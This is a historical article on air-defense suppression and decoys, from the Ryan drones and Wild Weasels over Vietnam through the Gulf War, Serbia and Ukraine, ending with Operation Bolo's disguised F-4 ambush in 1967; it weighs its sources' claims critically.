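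The fuze signal was especially hard to get because the fuze works in the last moments before the missile reaches its target. A receiver had to be on the target or very near it. The Air Force would not send a crew to do that, so it used the Model 147E, an unmanned aircraft that Ryan Aeronautical had developed from a target drone. The 147E carried receivers and a device that strengthened its radar echo to make it look like a more worthwhile target. It also transmitted what it recorded to another aircraft, so the data would survive if a missile destroyed the drone.

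The Air Force called the operation United Effort. Weapons and Warfare reports that the receivers on all three drones overheated on their first missions. One flight in October 1965 did bring back a photograph of a missile seconds before it exploded, according to Trench Art's *To Save Crews from Deadly Missiles Over Vietnam, The U.S. Air Force Sent Drones On Daring Suicide Missions*. By then only one drone was left. The Air Force sent it back to the United States for modification, and on 13 February 1966 it flew over North Vietnam again. When a battery fired at it, the drone recorded the fuze signal and relayed it to a supporting aircraft just before the missile destroyed it.

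Weapons and Warfare emphasizes a different signal, the command link the ground station used to steer the missile. Engineers could use a recording of it to build a receiver that warned a pilot when a missile was in the air, which is much more urgent than a warning that a radar is tracking the aircraft. They could also try to jam the commands. Data on the fuze could help them find ways to make the warhead explode early or not at all.

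Weapons and Warfare describes the mission as arguably a pivotal moment in the Vietnam War. This seems too strong, since SA-2s kept shooting down American aircraft until the end of the air war, but the mission was certainly worth the loss of one drone.

During a bombing pause from 24 December 1965 to 30 January 1966, the Air Force kept sending camera drones over North Vietnam and lost 16 of them in 24 missions, according to Trench Art's *American Drones ‘Shot Down’ Enemy Fighters Over North Vietnam*. Without the usual raids, the defenders had no bombers to distract them from the drones. Strategic Air Command, which ran the drone flights, responded by asking Ryan for a decoy drone to fly with each camera drone and draw fire away from it.

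### Quail and the problem of telling decoys apart

Strategic Air Command already had a decoy for its bombers, the ADM-20 Quail, a small jet with folding wings that a B-52 carried in its bomb bay. It flew at about the bomber's speed and altitude and produced a similar radar echo. B-52s would have launched Quails during an attack on the Soviet Union, when the defense would already have had its radars on, to make controllers send fighters and missiles after the wrong targets.

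The number of decoys matters less than whether operators can recognize them. Suppose ten bombers and thirty decoys face a defense that can fire ten missiles. If the operators can't tell bombers from decoys, about two or three missiles will go to real bombers. If they instead label each bomber and each decoy correctly 91 percent of the time, they will identify about nine of the bombers and mistake fewer than three of the decoys for bombers. If they fire only at those targets, nearly eight of the ten missiles will go to real bombers, and the decoys will have saved very few aircraft.

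Strategic Air Command's stock of Quail decoys peaked at 492 in 1963, and the Quail was fairly effective against the radars of that decade. The Air Force also fitted the Quails for low-level flight. As radars improved, the Quails became less reliable. In 1971 the head of Strategic Air Command wrote that the Quail was only slightly better than nothing. In a 1972 Air Force test, radar operators picked out the real aircraft 21 times out of 23, or 91 percent of the time, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

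The Pima Air & Space Museum explains that the Air Force turned to air-launched cruise missiles to keep the bombers away from the defenses. A cruise missile carries a warhead, so a controller who correctly identifies one still has to shoot it down.

### Samson and TALD

The next important decoy, Samson, was a much simpler device, an unpowered glider that produced the radar echo of an attacking aircraft. It was meant to make missile crews switch on their fire-control radars and fire, as Syrian crews did when Israel used it in 1982.

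Sources disagree about who developed Samson. Parsch (2002) writes in *IMI (Brunswick) ADM-141 TALD* that the American company Brunswick developed it and Israel Military Industries built it under license. Military Periscope's *ADM-141A TALD* credits the Israeli firm, under its Hebrew name Ta'as. Shapira (1989), in the internet discussion group post *Samson and Delilah TALDs*, calls it a joint project of 1976 that the U.S. Air Force had turned down. A joint project would explain why later writers credit different companies, but the post is weak evidence for one.

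After Israel's success, the U.S. Navy bought more than 2,000 Samsons and in December 1985 ordered an improved version, the Tactical Air-Launched Decoy, or TALD. It weighed 400 pounds and had a longer range than Samson, up to 70 miles when launched from high altitude, according to Naval Gazing (2020). It could also drop chaff, the modern equivalent of Window, or transmit deceptive signals.

The TALD was a glider, so its range depended on the height at which it was launched, a serious limitation for pilots who wanted to approach low. It also couldn't stay level for long without losing speed, which gave a patient radar operator a clue that it was a decoy. The Improved TALD solved both problems with a small jet engine and could fly a preprogrammed route of up to about 300 km.

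### Decoys over Iraq, January 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition spent months studying Iraq's air defenses and making its activity seem routine. Electronic intelligence aircraft flew along the Iraqi border, and France, which had built Iraq's computerized air defense network, supplied technical data. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) describes tankers, radar planes and fighter patrols repeating the same flight paths from September 1990, much as Israeli jets may have done before the Six-Day War. On the night of 17 January, Iraqi radar operators saw the usual pattern, while most of the attacking aircraft waited farther south, beyond Iraqi radar coverage.

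Stealth aircraft then bombed air defense headquarters, and cruise missiles struck the power grid. The planners expected the Iraqis to switch to emergency power and bring their radars back on. About forty minutes after the main attack began, when they thought this would happen, they sent a large force against the defenses around Baghdad. The Air Force survey lists what they planned to use and how many anti-radiation missiles, which home on the signal of a transmitting radar, the aircraft fired:

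| | Air Force, south of Baghdad | Navy, west of Baghdad |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 6 BQM-74 drones | TALDs from 4 A-6s |
| Jamming aircraft | 3 EF-111s | 3 EA-6Bs |
| Main aircraft with anti-radiation missiles | 12 F-4Gs | 10 F/A-18s, 8 A-7s |
| Anti-radiation missiles fired | 60 | 51 |

The BQM-74 was a Navy target drone, and the Air Force had converted 44 of them into decoys. Arms Control Wonk's *Scathe Mean in Desert Storm* (2015) reports that a unit that had operated ground-launched cruise missiles fired them from Saudi Arabia. The six drones in the table were those assigned to just one strike. dstorm.eu, a website about the war, reports that the unit launched 37 of a planned 38, mostly in groups of three, and that Iraqi aircraft intercepted one group. The rest flew more than 500 km, and drones circled Baghdad for up to twenty minutes.

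The drones were meant to provoke a reaction from the Iraqi network, and the TALDs from individual missile crews. When target-acquisition radars came on, American aircraft jammed them. The operators then transmitted for longer as they tried to find targets through the interference, which gave the anti-radiation missiles more time to home on the radars.

Iraqi radar activity dropped sharply. The dstorm.eu page says the radars probing for the drones "were immediately destroyed," but the Air Force survey is more cautious because damage reports didn't cover every radar. A radar that stopped transmitting may have been destroyed, or its crew may have switched it off. The difference hardly mattered to the pilots that night, but a crew could turn an intact radar back on later. The survey says individual radars remained a local threat, though the centralized defense never fully recovered.

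The drones may have "significantly reduced" coalition losses, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C* claims, but the page offers no comparison to support this. The coalition also used bombs, cruise missiles, jamming, stealth aircraft and anti-radiation missiles against the same defenses within hours, and the survey warns that it couldn't definitively establish what had caused the collapse.

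Writers also disagree about how strong those defenses were. Withington's *#DesertStorm30* calls them among the world's most sophisticated, but From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* argues that Iraq's 58 missile batteries could only thinly cover its strategic targets. If the defenses were weak, the decoys deserve less credit for defeating them.

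It may not even make sense to ask for the decoys' exact share of the result. In a hypothetical case, 40 percent of the radars transmit long enough for a missile to reach them without decoys, and 80 percent do with decoys. If missiles destroy half of the radars they can reach, the attackers destroy 20 percent of all the radars without decoys and 40 percent with them. Without missiles, they destroy none, however many decoys they send. By these comparisons, decoys account for half of the result and missiles for all of it, so the shares add up to more than the whole.

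Real aircraft could also have provoked the radars. According to the Air Force survey, bombers acted as "stimulators" in later attacks that night, as drones had earlier. This suggests that the decoys' main contribution was to fly first, when the danger was greatest, so that aircrews did not have to. The decoys probably also made the first missiles more effective, but they became less important after the first day, when Iraqi crews transmitted much less. The survey suggests that fear of anti-radiation missiles was perhaps the biggest single reason for the success against the air defenses. Insofar as the decoys helped the missiles hit more radars on the first night, they contributed to that fear.

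Iraqi gunners and missile crews still fired at TALDs in 2003, especially at night, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2003). The brief report gives no figures for how often this happened, but twelve years after the first attacks, at least some crews evidently couldn't tell the decoys from aircraft or didn't want to risk ignoring a real one.

### MALD

In 1995 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began work on a smaller decoy, the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD). DARPA's *Miniature Air-Launched Decoy* traces the idea to chaff. The agency wanted a decoy that could imitate virtually any aircraft and cost less than $30,000, about a fifth of the price StrategyPage gives for a TALD. The first version flew in 1999 but never entered service. The Air Force wanted more range, which required a larger decoy, and according to Defense Industry Daily the price rose to about $120,000.

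A missile crew facing MALDs can keep its radar off and let whatever is coming pass, or switch it on and reveal its position. Either choice is dangerous if real aircraft are following the decoys. Iraqi crews faced the same choice in 1991.

Starting in fiscal year 2012, the Air Force bought only MALD-J, a version of the MALD decoy that also carries a jammer. DOT&E's *Miniature Air Launched Decoy (MALD) and MALD-Jammer (MALD-J)*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes MALD-J as imitating a strike aircraft while also keeping radars from establishing a track on the real ones. Radar operators had made the Quail decoy nearly useless by learning to recognize it, but a MALD-J can still jam a radar after the operator recognizes it as a decoy.

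## Radar crews against anti-radiation missiles, from Vietnam to Ukraine

American pilots had been attacking transmitting radars for 25 years when American decoys tempted Iraqi crews to switch on their radars in 1991. These attacks exploit a missile crew's need to keep transmitting while it guides its weapon. The crew may lose its radar and some of its members if it transmits, but staying silent lets the bombers through.

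The longer a radar crew transmits, the more danger it faces. North Vietnam's SA-2 missile depended on a fire-control radar that NATO called Fan Song. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Take It Down! The Wild Weasels in Vietnam* (2010) reports that a Fan Song crew needed about 75 seconds to acquire a target and fire. The missile could reach a fighter 17 miles away, and at its top speed of Mach 3.5 it took roughly 25 seconds to cover that distance. A crew firing at that range therefore had to transmit for about 100 seconds, and any American aircraft with a suitable receiver could use that time to find the radar.

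### Wild Weasels as bait, 1965 to 1972

When American reconnaissance found the first missile sites in North Vietnam in April 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to let the Air Force bomb them, since Soviet technicians might die. One of his assistants doubted that the North Vietnamese would ever use the missiles. After a battery shot down an F-4 that July, the White House approved a retaliatory raid, but the battery had already moved. In its place stood dummy missiles, with hidden anti-aircraft guns around them. The North Vietnamese evidently expected the Americans to attack the place where the battery had fired, and their guns shot down four aircraft. (ADBR's *First and Last, but Always?* gives a loss of six aircraft out of 46, in attacks on two sites.)

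The Air Force then began a rush project called Wild Weasel, which fitted radar receivers to two-seat F-100F fighters and put an electronic warfare officer in the back seat to interpret the signals. The first four aircraft reached Southeast Asia in November 1965, and their volunteer crews planned to finish training in combat, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *The Pioneers*. Anti-aircraft fire brought down one of them on 20 December, according to the museum's *The First Loss*. Two days later another crew had the project's first success, against a site northwest of Hanoi. In 1966 the faster F-105F replaced the F-100F, carrying the Shrike anti-radiation missile.

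The Weasels flew several minutes ahead of the bombers and offered themselves as targets. Leo Thorsness, who led the Weasels at Takhli air base in Thailand, said they flew "high enough to let somebody shoot at us" and low enough to dive on whoever did. When a Fan Song radar beam hit their aircraft, the crew heard a crackle in their headsets that they called the rattlesnake. They could then attack the radar themselves or mark the site for other aircraft to bomb. If the missile crew kept its radar off, the bombers could pass. Either response helped the Americans, so it was worth risking a few aircraft.

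Getting bombers past the missile batteries soon mattered more than destroying the batteries. The Air Force had so few Weasels that it needed all of them as escorts and could not send any to hunt on their own. They arrived before the bombers and left after them, because missile crews often kept their radars off while Weasels were nearby.

The North Vietnamese shot down all seven F-105F Weasels at Takhli within six weeks, and by the end of the war the Air Force had lost 48 Weasel aircraft in combat. An SA-2 could reach about twice as far as a Shrike, so a missile crew could often fire first. Weasels usually escaped an SA-2 by diving steeply to below 3,000 feet, where the missile was ineffective. The North Vietnamese had learned to expect this and covered those altitudes with guns.

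In 1965 the North Vietnamese shot down 5.7 American aircraft for every 100 missiles they fired. In 1967 they fired 3,202 missiles and shot down 56 aircraft, or 1.7 per 100, and the next year the rate fell below one. The Weasels were only partly responsible for the decline. American aircraft were also carrying jamming pods, and pilots had learned that they could usually dodge an SA-2, which turned poorly, if they saw it in time. Fear of the Weasels led some missile crews to shut down, but North Vietnam as a whole fired more missiles every year until the bombing halt of 1968. The Americans seem to have reduced the missiles' accuracy more than the number fired.

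The number of batteries the Americans destroyed is less clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a Weasel veteran who reported a Soviet general's figures. By these figures, North Vietnam received 98 missile systems and 7,500 missiles and had 45 sites and 2,300 missiles left at the end, so it used or lost 5,200 missiles. However, the American counts for 1967 and for Linebacker, the 1972 bombing campaign, already total 7,446 launches. Either the general's figures are too low or American aircrews counted some missiles more than once. If they overcounted, the missiles were more accurate than the percentages suggest.

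### How defenders answered

North Vietnamese crews could pack up a site and have it working elsewhere within six hours, so a day-old photograph was a poor guide to where the missiles were. They camouflaged their sites and built dummies. They also exploited American rules by putting batteries in areas that pilots weren't allowed to bomb. Many were within ten miles of Hanoi, where the United States permitted attacks only occasionally and only on specific targets.

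By 1970, North Vietnamese crews were tracking American reconnaissance flights with long-range radars, whose signals the Wild Weasels couldn't detect, and passing the data to the missile batteries. With this help, a Fan Song crew didn't have to search for a target and could wait until the last moment to switch on its radar.

The timing also defeated an American rule. The Weasels were then escorting reconnaissance aircraft, and they could attack a site only after its Fan Song radar had come on against them or the aircraft they were protecting. The rule treated that signal as the sign of hostile intent, but the defenders had learned to withhold it until they were nearly ready to fire. They launched about 200 missiles in one four-month period. General John Lavelle, who commanded the Air Force in Vietnam, reasoned that the whole network was already working against his aircraft whenever they appeared,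 so his aircraft could attack it at any time. His command carried out planned strikes and falsely reported them as responses to enemy fire. The Air Force dismissed him in 1972.

Radar crews also use decoy emitters, cheap transmitters that imitate a radar's signal. The attacker wastes an anti-radiation missile on the decoy, or hesitates because one of several signals may be false. American decoys fooled Iraqi missile crews in roughly the same way.

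All of these measures have drawbacks, and even those that work against anti-radiation missiles usually make the defense worse at shooting down aircraft. A battery can't fire while it is on the road. A crew that switches on its radar late has less time to correct a bad track, and one that relies on distant radars may lose track of its targets if the enemy jams them or cuts the link.

American pilots found a way to counter late switch-on too. Late in the Vietnam War, they began firing anti-radiation missiles at places where they expected a radar, before it came on. A crew that then switched on would already have a missile in the air nearby. Hewitt, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, thought this worked well in the American raid on Libya in 1986 but was unsuitable for a long campaign. As a hypothetical example, if every raid needs four missiles to keep nearby radars quiet, and there are two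 raids a day, a three-day operation uses 24 missiles. An eleven-week operation uses 616, and the batteries may still be there when it ends.

### Iraq, 1991

Against Iraq, the coalition used a faster anti-radiation missile, the HARM. *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (Lambeth, 2002), an article based on Lambeth's study for the RAND Corporation, is the best short account of what followed in Iraq and later in Serbia. (SEAD is the suppression of enemy air defenses.) Coalition sensors recorded nearly 100 radar emissions in the first four hours of the war, and coalition aircraft fired more than 500 HARMs in the first 24 hours. By the sixth day, emissions from Iraq's missile, gun and early-warning radars had fallen by 95 percent.

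Captain Dan Hampton, who flew F-16s in a Weasel squadron based in Turkey, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weasels at War* (1991) that the skies became "deathly quiet" on about the eighth day. Iraq was sending its best aircraft to Iran to save them, but his squadron suspected a trap because the Iraqis had moved mobile missiles into the mountains near Iran and fighters to their northern bases. Hampton also saw the Iraqis dismantle many missile sites and put them into storage, so part of the 95 percent fall came from crews who had packed up rather than from crews too frightened to switch on. After the second week he saw only occasional missile launches, all unguided.

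Hampton's squadron often came home with its HARMs unfired because no radars were transmitting for them to home on. It had temporarily suppressed the Iraqi defenses but hadn't destroyed them. Hampton pointed out that a HARM hits the radar and does little damage to the missiles. The Iraqis could repair or replace a radar, or fire the missiles without one. The squadron therefore kept some aircraft armed with HARMs in case a radar came on, and sent others to bomb the silent sites.

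Hampton's F-16s destroyed nine missile sites and 24 gun positions in this way. Defense Media Network credits the F-4G, the Weasel aircraft of that war, with 74 percent of the missile radars destroyed, for the loss of one F-4G. These counts are partial and don't give a total for Iraq's 58 missile batteries. Silence protected Iraqi crews poorly because Hampton's squadron already knew where most of the important sites were, so a battery that had stopped transmitting but hadn't moved was still easy to bomb.

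### A radio call instead of a missile

American pilots called "Magnum" over the radio when they fired a HARM, to warn others on their side, and the Iraqis often listened to those frequencies. According to the fighter pilot Russell Gregory, in Smithsonian magazine's *Above & Beyond*, late in the war many pilots called "Magnum" without firing anything when a missile radar locked on to them, and the Iraqi crew quickly shut the radar down. Gregory had heard that even B-52s and unarmed reconnaissance aircraft did this.

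His account is one pilot's recollection, and part of it is hearsay, but the crews' behavior makes sense. The Weasels of 1965 had exploited a crew's need to transmit. By 1991 so many crews had learned to stop transmitting when they expected a missile that the shutdown had become predictable too, and a pilot could trigger it with one word. The bluff depended on Iraqi skill at radio interception, because a crew that couldn't hear American pilots would have kept transmitting.

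A crew might shut down its radar even if it knew that most of the calls were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one call in five is real and that a real HARM has a 30 percent chance of destroying the radar. A crew that ignores a call then runs a 6 percent risk of losing its radar. If its own missile has a 2 percent chance of hitting the aircraft, the crew is three times as likely to lose its radar as to shoot the aircraft down. If only one call in fifty is real, the risk falls to 0.6 percent and staying on looks much better. The bluff therefore depends on pilots firing real missiles fairly often.

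After the war, American, British and French aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq. Gregory was over northern Iraq in March 1994 when an SA-3 battery near Mosul fired at the patrol. For several weeks, Iraqi radars had occasionally come on, typically for about a minute, and American intelligence officers thought the Iraqis might be testing new parts. On this day the "Magnum" call was real, and the HARMs destroyed the battery's tracking radar. Two F-16s then attacked the battery's missiles with cluster bombs but apparently missed, and F-15Es later destroyed the missiles with laser-guided bombs.

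One engagement is not enough to establish how often Iraqi crews fired during the years of patrols or how many batteries they lost. But the brief transmissions may have been more than equipment tests. Lambeth writes that Iraqi crews in these zones first developed the methods that Serbian crews later used to survive, and he thinks these methods should not have surprised American planners in 1999.

### Serbia, 1999

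Starting in March 1999, NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to stop its campaign in Kosovo. The Serbs had moved most of their missile batteries out of their known garrisons before the first strikes, and they kept their radars off most of the time. NATO's pilots had expected a defense like Iraq's, with many radars transmitting at once. Admiral Leighton Smith, a retired NATO commander, compared finding the batteries to "digging out potatoes one at a time."

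A Marine commander told the *New York Times* that Serbian crews would transmit for 20 seconds and then shut down. They could switch on so briefly because radars in the north tracked NATO aircraft and passed the data south over buried telephone lines to batteries and gun crews with no working radar nearby. Some crews tracked their targets with optical equipment, which gives off no signal. NATO governments refused to let the air force bomb the most troublesome early-warning radars, in Montenegro, so the Serbs usually knew when a raid was coming.

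The American F-16CJ, which had succeeded the F-4G as the main Weasel aircraft, often could not respond to such brief transmissions in time. By the time its pilot noticed a launch and fired a HARM, the Serbian missile would already have reached its target. NATO pilots fired at least 743 HARMs, and because of this delay they fired well over half of them preemptively, as the Americans had begun to do in Vietnam.

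Air & Space Forces Magazine published the US Defense Department's figures for the Serbian side. For missiles fired, they are lower than the ones Lambeth took from an Air Force fact sheet:

| Serbian weapon | Units destroyed | Share of total | Missiles fired, Defense Department | Missiles fired, Lambeth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-2 | 2 | 67% | not given | not given |
| SA-3 | 10 | 70% | 175 | not given |
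| SA-6 | 3 | 10% | 266 | 477 |
| Shoulder-fired missiles | not given | not given | 106 | 124 |
| Unidentified | not given | not given | 126 | not given |
| All | 15 | not given | 673 | over 800 |

The unidentified missiles may explain some of the gap, but even if all 126 were SA-6s, the Defense Department's count would still be 85 short of Lambeth's. Pilots' reports were hard to reconcile. Lambeth describes how ten pilots might report a missile as unguided while the pilot it was following fought to escape it. After removing duplicate reports, analysts concluded that perhaps a third of the missiles had been guided.

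Radar silence mainly protected the Serbian missile crews that could also move quickly, so the common view that Serbia's missile force survived by hiding is only partly right. NATO could confirm destroying only three of about 25 SA-6 batteries, which travel on their own tracked vehicles. But it destroyed most of the SA-3s, which take longer to move, and two of what were apparently three SA-2 battalions.

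Serbian crews fired irregularly, launching only a few missiles on the first night and fewer than ten SA-6s on the second, but dozens on some later nights. An article on the website of Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and supplies US Air Force equipment, says the Serbs showed resilience by firing as many missiles on the last day of the war as on the first. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they fired so few on the first day, but it does show that they still had missiles and working launchers after eleven weeks of bombing.

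The Serbs fired more than 800 missiles and shot down two aircraft, one of them an F-117 stealth bomber. Even if only a third of the missiles were guided, fewer than one guided missile in a hundred brought down an aircraft. Jamming, evasive flying and the 1,479 decoys that American aircraft towed all contributed to this, but the Serbs also gave up accuracy when they chose to fire without radar.

NATO suppressed the Serbian missiles without destroying most of the mobile ones, and both sides could reasonably claim success. NATO's pilots bombed Serbia for 78 days with hardly any losses, and Serbia gave in. The Serbian crews kept most of their SA-6s and made the campaign much more expensive. NATO had to send extra aircraft to protect each raid, and it kept its most valuable reconnaissance planes farther away than it wanted. Its fighters stayed above 15,000 feet for most of the campaign, although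 Lambeth attributes this mainly to guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Those weapons need no radar, so more HARMs would hardly have let the fighters fly lower.

General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, said his staff gradually realized that the Serbs meant to survive and weren't "willing to die to shoot down an airplane." In Lambeth's view, the missile crews could put survival first because NATO aircraft had trouble finding Serbian troops in the field, so the army could manage without much air defense. If the bombing had killed many soldiers, he argues, army leaders would have demanded a more aggressive defense, and the crews would have shot down more aircraft and lost more batteries.

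The press also reported, and Lambeth repeats with some caution, that American specialists had put false targets into the Serbian air defense computers. This may have kept some crews quiet, but it can't explain why the batteries had dispersed before the war began. The crews had probably planned to stay silent from the start.

### Ukraine since 2022

In August 2022 the United States confirmed that it had given Ukraine anti-radiation missiles, called HARMs. Technicians fitted them to Ukraine's Soviet-built MiG-29 fighters, which had no equipment for passing target data to an American missile, so Ukrainian pilots probably relied a good deal on radar locations programmed before takeoff. Hampton's F-16s had used HARMs in a similar way in 1991, and he thought his pilots would have wasted many of the missiles without an F-4G to find the radars. The Pentagon listed HARMs in its published aid without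 giving a quantity, so the number fired in Ukraine is uncertain. The number of batteries they destroyed is also uncertain. Their most important effect may have been to make Russian crews shut down their radars, as American missiles had done in Iraq.

Ukraine has since come to rely heavily on drones to attack Russian radars. Drones don't need a signal to home on, so once someone has found a radar, a drone can hit it whether or not it is transmitting. Stanovych (2026) reported in *A Ukrainian Hornet drone hit a Russian radar* that a Hornet drone struck a radar 120 km behind the front in September 2026. The radar was probably a Nebo-M, worth about $100 million.

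Ukraine's claims are large and hard to check. Its security service, the SBU, said at the end of 2025 that its Alpha special forces had destroyed more than 500 Russian air defense systems since the start of the full-scale invasion. Digi24's Romanian report *Ucrainenii au provocat pierderi de 4 miliarde de dolari apărării aeriene ruse* notes that journalists couldn't confirm when or where the SBU's footage was filmed. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, claimed that 80 systems had been hit over the winter and early spring of 2026, 23 of them in the first half of March, according to UNN's *Ukraine increasingly degrades both Russian offensive and defensive capabilities* (2026). Militarnyi's *Ukraine Set Record for Destroying Russian Air Defense Systems and Radar Stations* (2026) reported a new monthly high that September.

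A "system" in these counts is often much less than a battery. The Ukrainian defense ministry's list for September, in UA.News' *In September 2026, the Ukrainian Armed Forces destroyed Russian aircraft* (2026), includes two S-400 launchers in the Bryansk region and one S-400 radar in Sochi. An S-400 battery can keep firing after losing a launcher, but losing its fire-control radar is far more serious. Brovdi's figure is also for systems hit, some of which Russia can presumably repair.

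These reports count damaged equipment, not the missiles that Russian crews fired, so they can't show whether Russia's rate of fire has fallen. The SBU says its strikes opened corridors for Ukrainian drones to fly deep into Russia. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also concluded that losses of radars and missile systems had exposed other targets in the Russian rear. Both claims are plausible, since Ukrainian drones have kept reaching such targets, but Russia's defenses would have gaps anyway because they have an enormous area to cover.

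Switching off their radars is probably a worse option for Russian crews than it was for Serbian ones. Serbia's army could get by without much help from its missile batteries, but Russia has to defend refineries, airfields and ports that are attacked often and can't be moved. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Struck Three Radar Stations That Provided Air Defense* (2026) reports that in November 2026 drones hit three radars protecting the Baltic port of Ust-Luga, hundreds of kilometers from the front. Switching those radars off would have made them harder to find, but the port would have lost the warning they provided.

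## Operation Bolo and North Vietnamese fighter control, 1967

North Vietnam defended its airspace with both missiles and fighters, but it had very few modern fighters. At the end of 1966, American intelligence estimated that it had only 16 MiG-21s, small, fast Soviet interceptors that each carried two heat-seeking missiles. Most of its other fighters were older MiG-17s. North Vietnamese commanders were careful about when they risked a MiG-21, and on 2 January 1967 American pilots exploited this in an ambush called Operation Bolo.

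### Which aircraft the MiGs attacked

MiG-21 pilots flew under ground-controlled intercept, so controllers chose their targets. A controller typically guided a pilot in behind an American formation. The pilot fired a missile and left before the Americans could turn to fight him.

North Vietnamese MiG pilots usually targeted the F-105, the fighter-bomber that did most of the bombing around Hanoi. An F-105 full of bombs was slow to turn and a poor match for a MiG-21. The F-4 Phantom was much more dangerous, and American pilots noticed that the MiGs tended to avoid it. *Aces and Aerial Victories* (Futrell, Hasselwander and colleagues, 1976), an official American history, reports that North Vietnamese pilots generally didn't fight when they were at a disadvantage. It suggests that their commanders wanted to save aircraft they had to get from abroad and to introduce new pilots to combat gradually.

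The MiGs could succeed without shooting anyone down, because an F-105 pilot who dropped his bombs early to fight or escape had failed to bomb his target. According to figures quoted in Antuña's case study of military deception, *Operation BOLO Research Paper*, MiG-21s shot down two F-105s in December 1966 and forced a fifth of all strike sorties to drop their bombs early. Zampini's *Operation Bolo, 2 Jan 1967* (2002) reports that the MiG-21 regiment claimed nine F-105s that month. Even if the higher figure is right, the wasted bombing sorties probably mattered more than the lost aircraft.

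Washington did not let American pilots attack the MiGs on the ground, because it feared killing Soviet or Chinese advisers at the airfields. Colonel Robin Olds, who took command of the 8th Tactical Fighter Wing at Ubon, Thailand, in September 1966, therefore had to get the MiGs into the air. The North Vietnamese were unlikely to send them up if they knew F-4s were waiting.

### How controllers recognized an F-105

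North Vietnamese controllers could use the Americans' regular flight patterns to tell F-105s from F-4s. The radar echo alone probably wasn't enough, because both were large, fast jets. John B. Stone, the wing's tactics officer, recalled in HistoryNet's account that "everyone went the same route, the same time of day." F-4s flew in separate formations between the F-105s, four or five minutes apart, so a controller who recognized one formation could guess what the next one was. According to Halvorsen's *OPERATION BOLO*, signals analysts in Hanoi had also learned to distinguish the two types by their radio frequencies and call signs.

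The F-105s' jamming pods also helped the North Vietnamese identify them. In the autumn of 1966, F-105s began carrying the QRC-160, a pod that interfered with the radars directing missiles and anti-aircraft guns. It worked best when four aircraft flew about 1,500 feet apart and weaved up and down, so that their jamming combined. The pods greatly reduced the F-105s' losses to missiles, but receivers on the ground could detect the jamming transmissions. Because there were too few pods to equip the F-4s as well, the signal identified the aircraft as F-105s. Ripps writes in *Fighter pilot father, son recount ambush over Vietnam* that North Vietnamese missile operators had come to recognize the signal as unique to the F-105.

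As the pods made their missiles less effective against F-105s, the North Vietnamese sent up more MiGs. Their batteries also fired more at the F-4s, which had no pods, and in December American commanders stopped F-4 escorts from entering areas covered by the missiles. A controller who detected the pods could therefore infer that F-105s were coming and that their escorts were probably some distance away. The pods were still worth carrying, since the missiles had been a greater threat than the MiGs.

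### The plan

Olds and Stone planned to disguise F-4s as F-105s. HistoryNet credits Stone with the idea, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MiG Sweep* (1998) describes Olds pressing two generals for an ambush before the planning team began work. Olds may have wanted an ambush, and Stone may have suggested the disguise.

The F-4s would copy the route, altitude, speed and radio chatter of an F-105 raid. They would fly at 480 knots as far as the Red River, then accelerate to 540 knots and spread into the formation F-105s used when carrying jamming pods. They would carry the pods too, but no bombs. Each F-4 would have four radar-guided Sparrow missiles and four heat-seeking Sidewinders.

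Seven flights of F-4s from Ubon, normally four aircraft each, would pose as the bombers. Another five flights from Da Nang in South Vietnam would approach from the east, circle over the airfields and block the way to China. The planners calculated that a MiG-21 could stay in the air for only about 55 minutes if it fought. They scheduled the flights to arrive five minutes apart, hoping that any surviving MiGs would be unable to land and would run out of fuel.

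American pilots normally had to see a target before firing at it, so they couldn't make full use of the Sparrow missile's range. For Bolo, the planners initially kept other American aircraft out of the area so that the first three flights could fire at any aircraft that appeared on their radar.

General William Momyer, who commanded the American air force in Vietnam, approved the plan on 22 December. Stephen's *Operation BOLO* draws on Momyer's 1978 book to explain the timing. The mission would follow the Christmas and New Year pause in the bombing, when MiGs had previously been especially active.

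The disguise was not perfect, because the F-4s almost certainly did not use F-105 call signs. Antuña and Ripps say that they did, and Olds wrote the same. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the flights used car names, including Olds, Ford and Rambler, and that Olds was dismayed when he found out. Pilots' own accounts of the fight also use these names. F-4 escorts often flew under car names, so an alert listener might have become suspicious. Olds told his pilots to call each other by their first names.

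Antuña adds that the pods arrived only the night before the mission, and the crews had no time to practice flying like F-105s. Nobody had checked whether the pods would produce the same signals on a different aircraft. Olds couldn't wait for a test or for better weather because he had the pods on loan for seven days.

### 2 January 1967

Bad weather delayed the mission by a day. On 2 January solid cloud still covered the MiG bases, with its top at about 7,000 feet. Olds led the first flight over Phuc Yen, a base 19 miles north of Hanoi, at about three in the afternoon and found no MiGs in the air.

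North Vietnamese controllers often kept their fighters on the ground when they thought cloud would spoil the American bombing, and this time they delayed takeoff by about 15 minutes. According to Vietnamese accounts, the high command had forbidden the pilots to take off until the raid was within 40 km. Olds knew none of this and had to consider calling off the mission. He flew past the airfield and turned back. The second flight was about to arrive, so he canceled permission to fire at unidentified aircraft, giving up one of the plan's main advantages before anyone had benefited from it.

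As the second flight arrived, MiG-21s began to climb out of the cloud. They came up singly or in small groups, without joining up first, and found the F-4s above them. Linguists aboard two American C-130s over the Gulf of Tonkin were listening to North Vietnamese radio. According to a declassified Air Force history quoted in Trevithick's *Spies Helped the U.S. Air Force*, they heard one pilot complain, "You briefed us to expect F-105s!"

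This radio call is the best evidence that the disguise worked, because it shows that the North Vietnamese had mistaken the formation for F-105s and hadn't just sent fighters against an unknown raid. (Trevithick also says the Americans lost an F-4, but the U.S. Air Force's official history of the battle reports no American losses.) The cloud also helped by hiding the F-4s from ground observers who could have recognized them.

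Only the first three flights, twelve F-4s in all, fought. In about twelve minutes they fired 18 Sparrows and 12 Sidewinders and claimed seven MiG-21s. Ground controllers then warned the remaining MiG pilots, who dived for home. The other four flights from Ubon arrived after the fight had ended.

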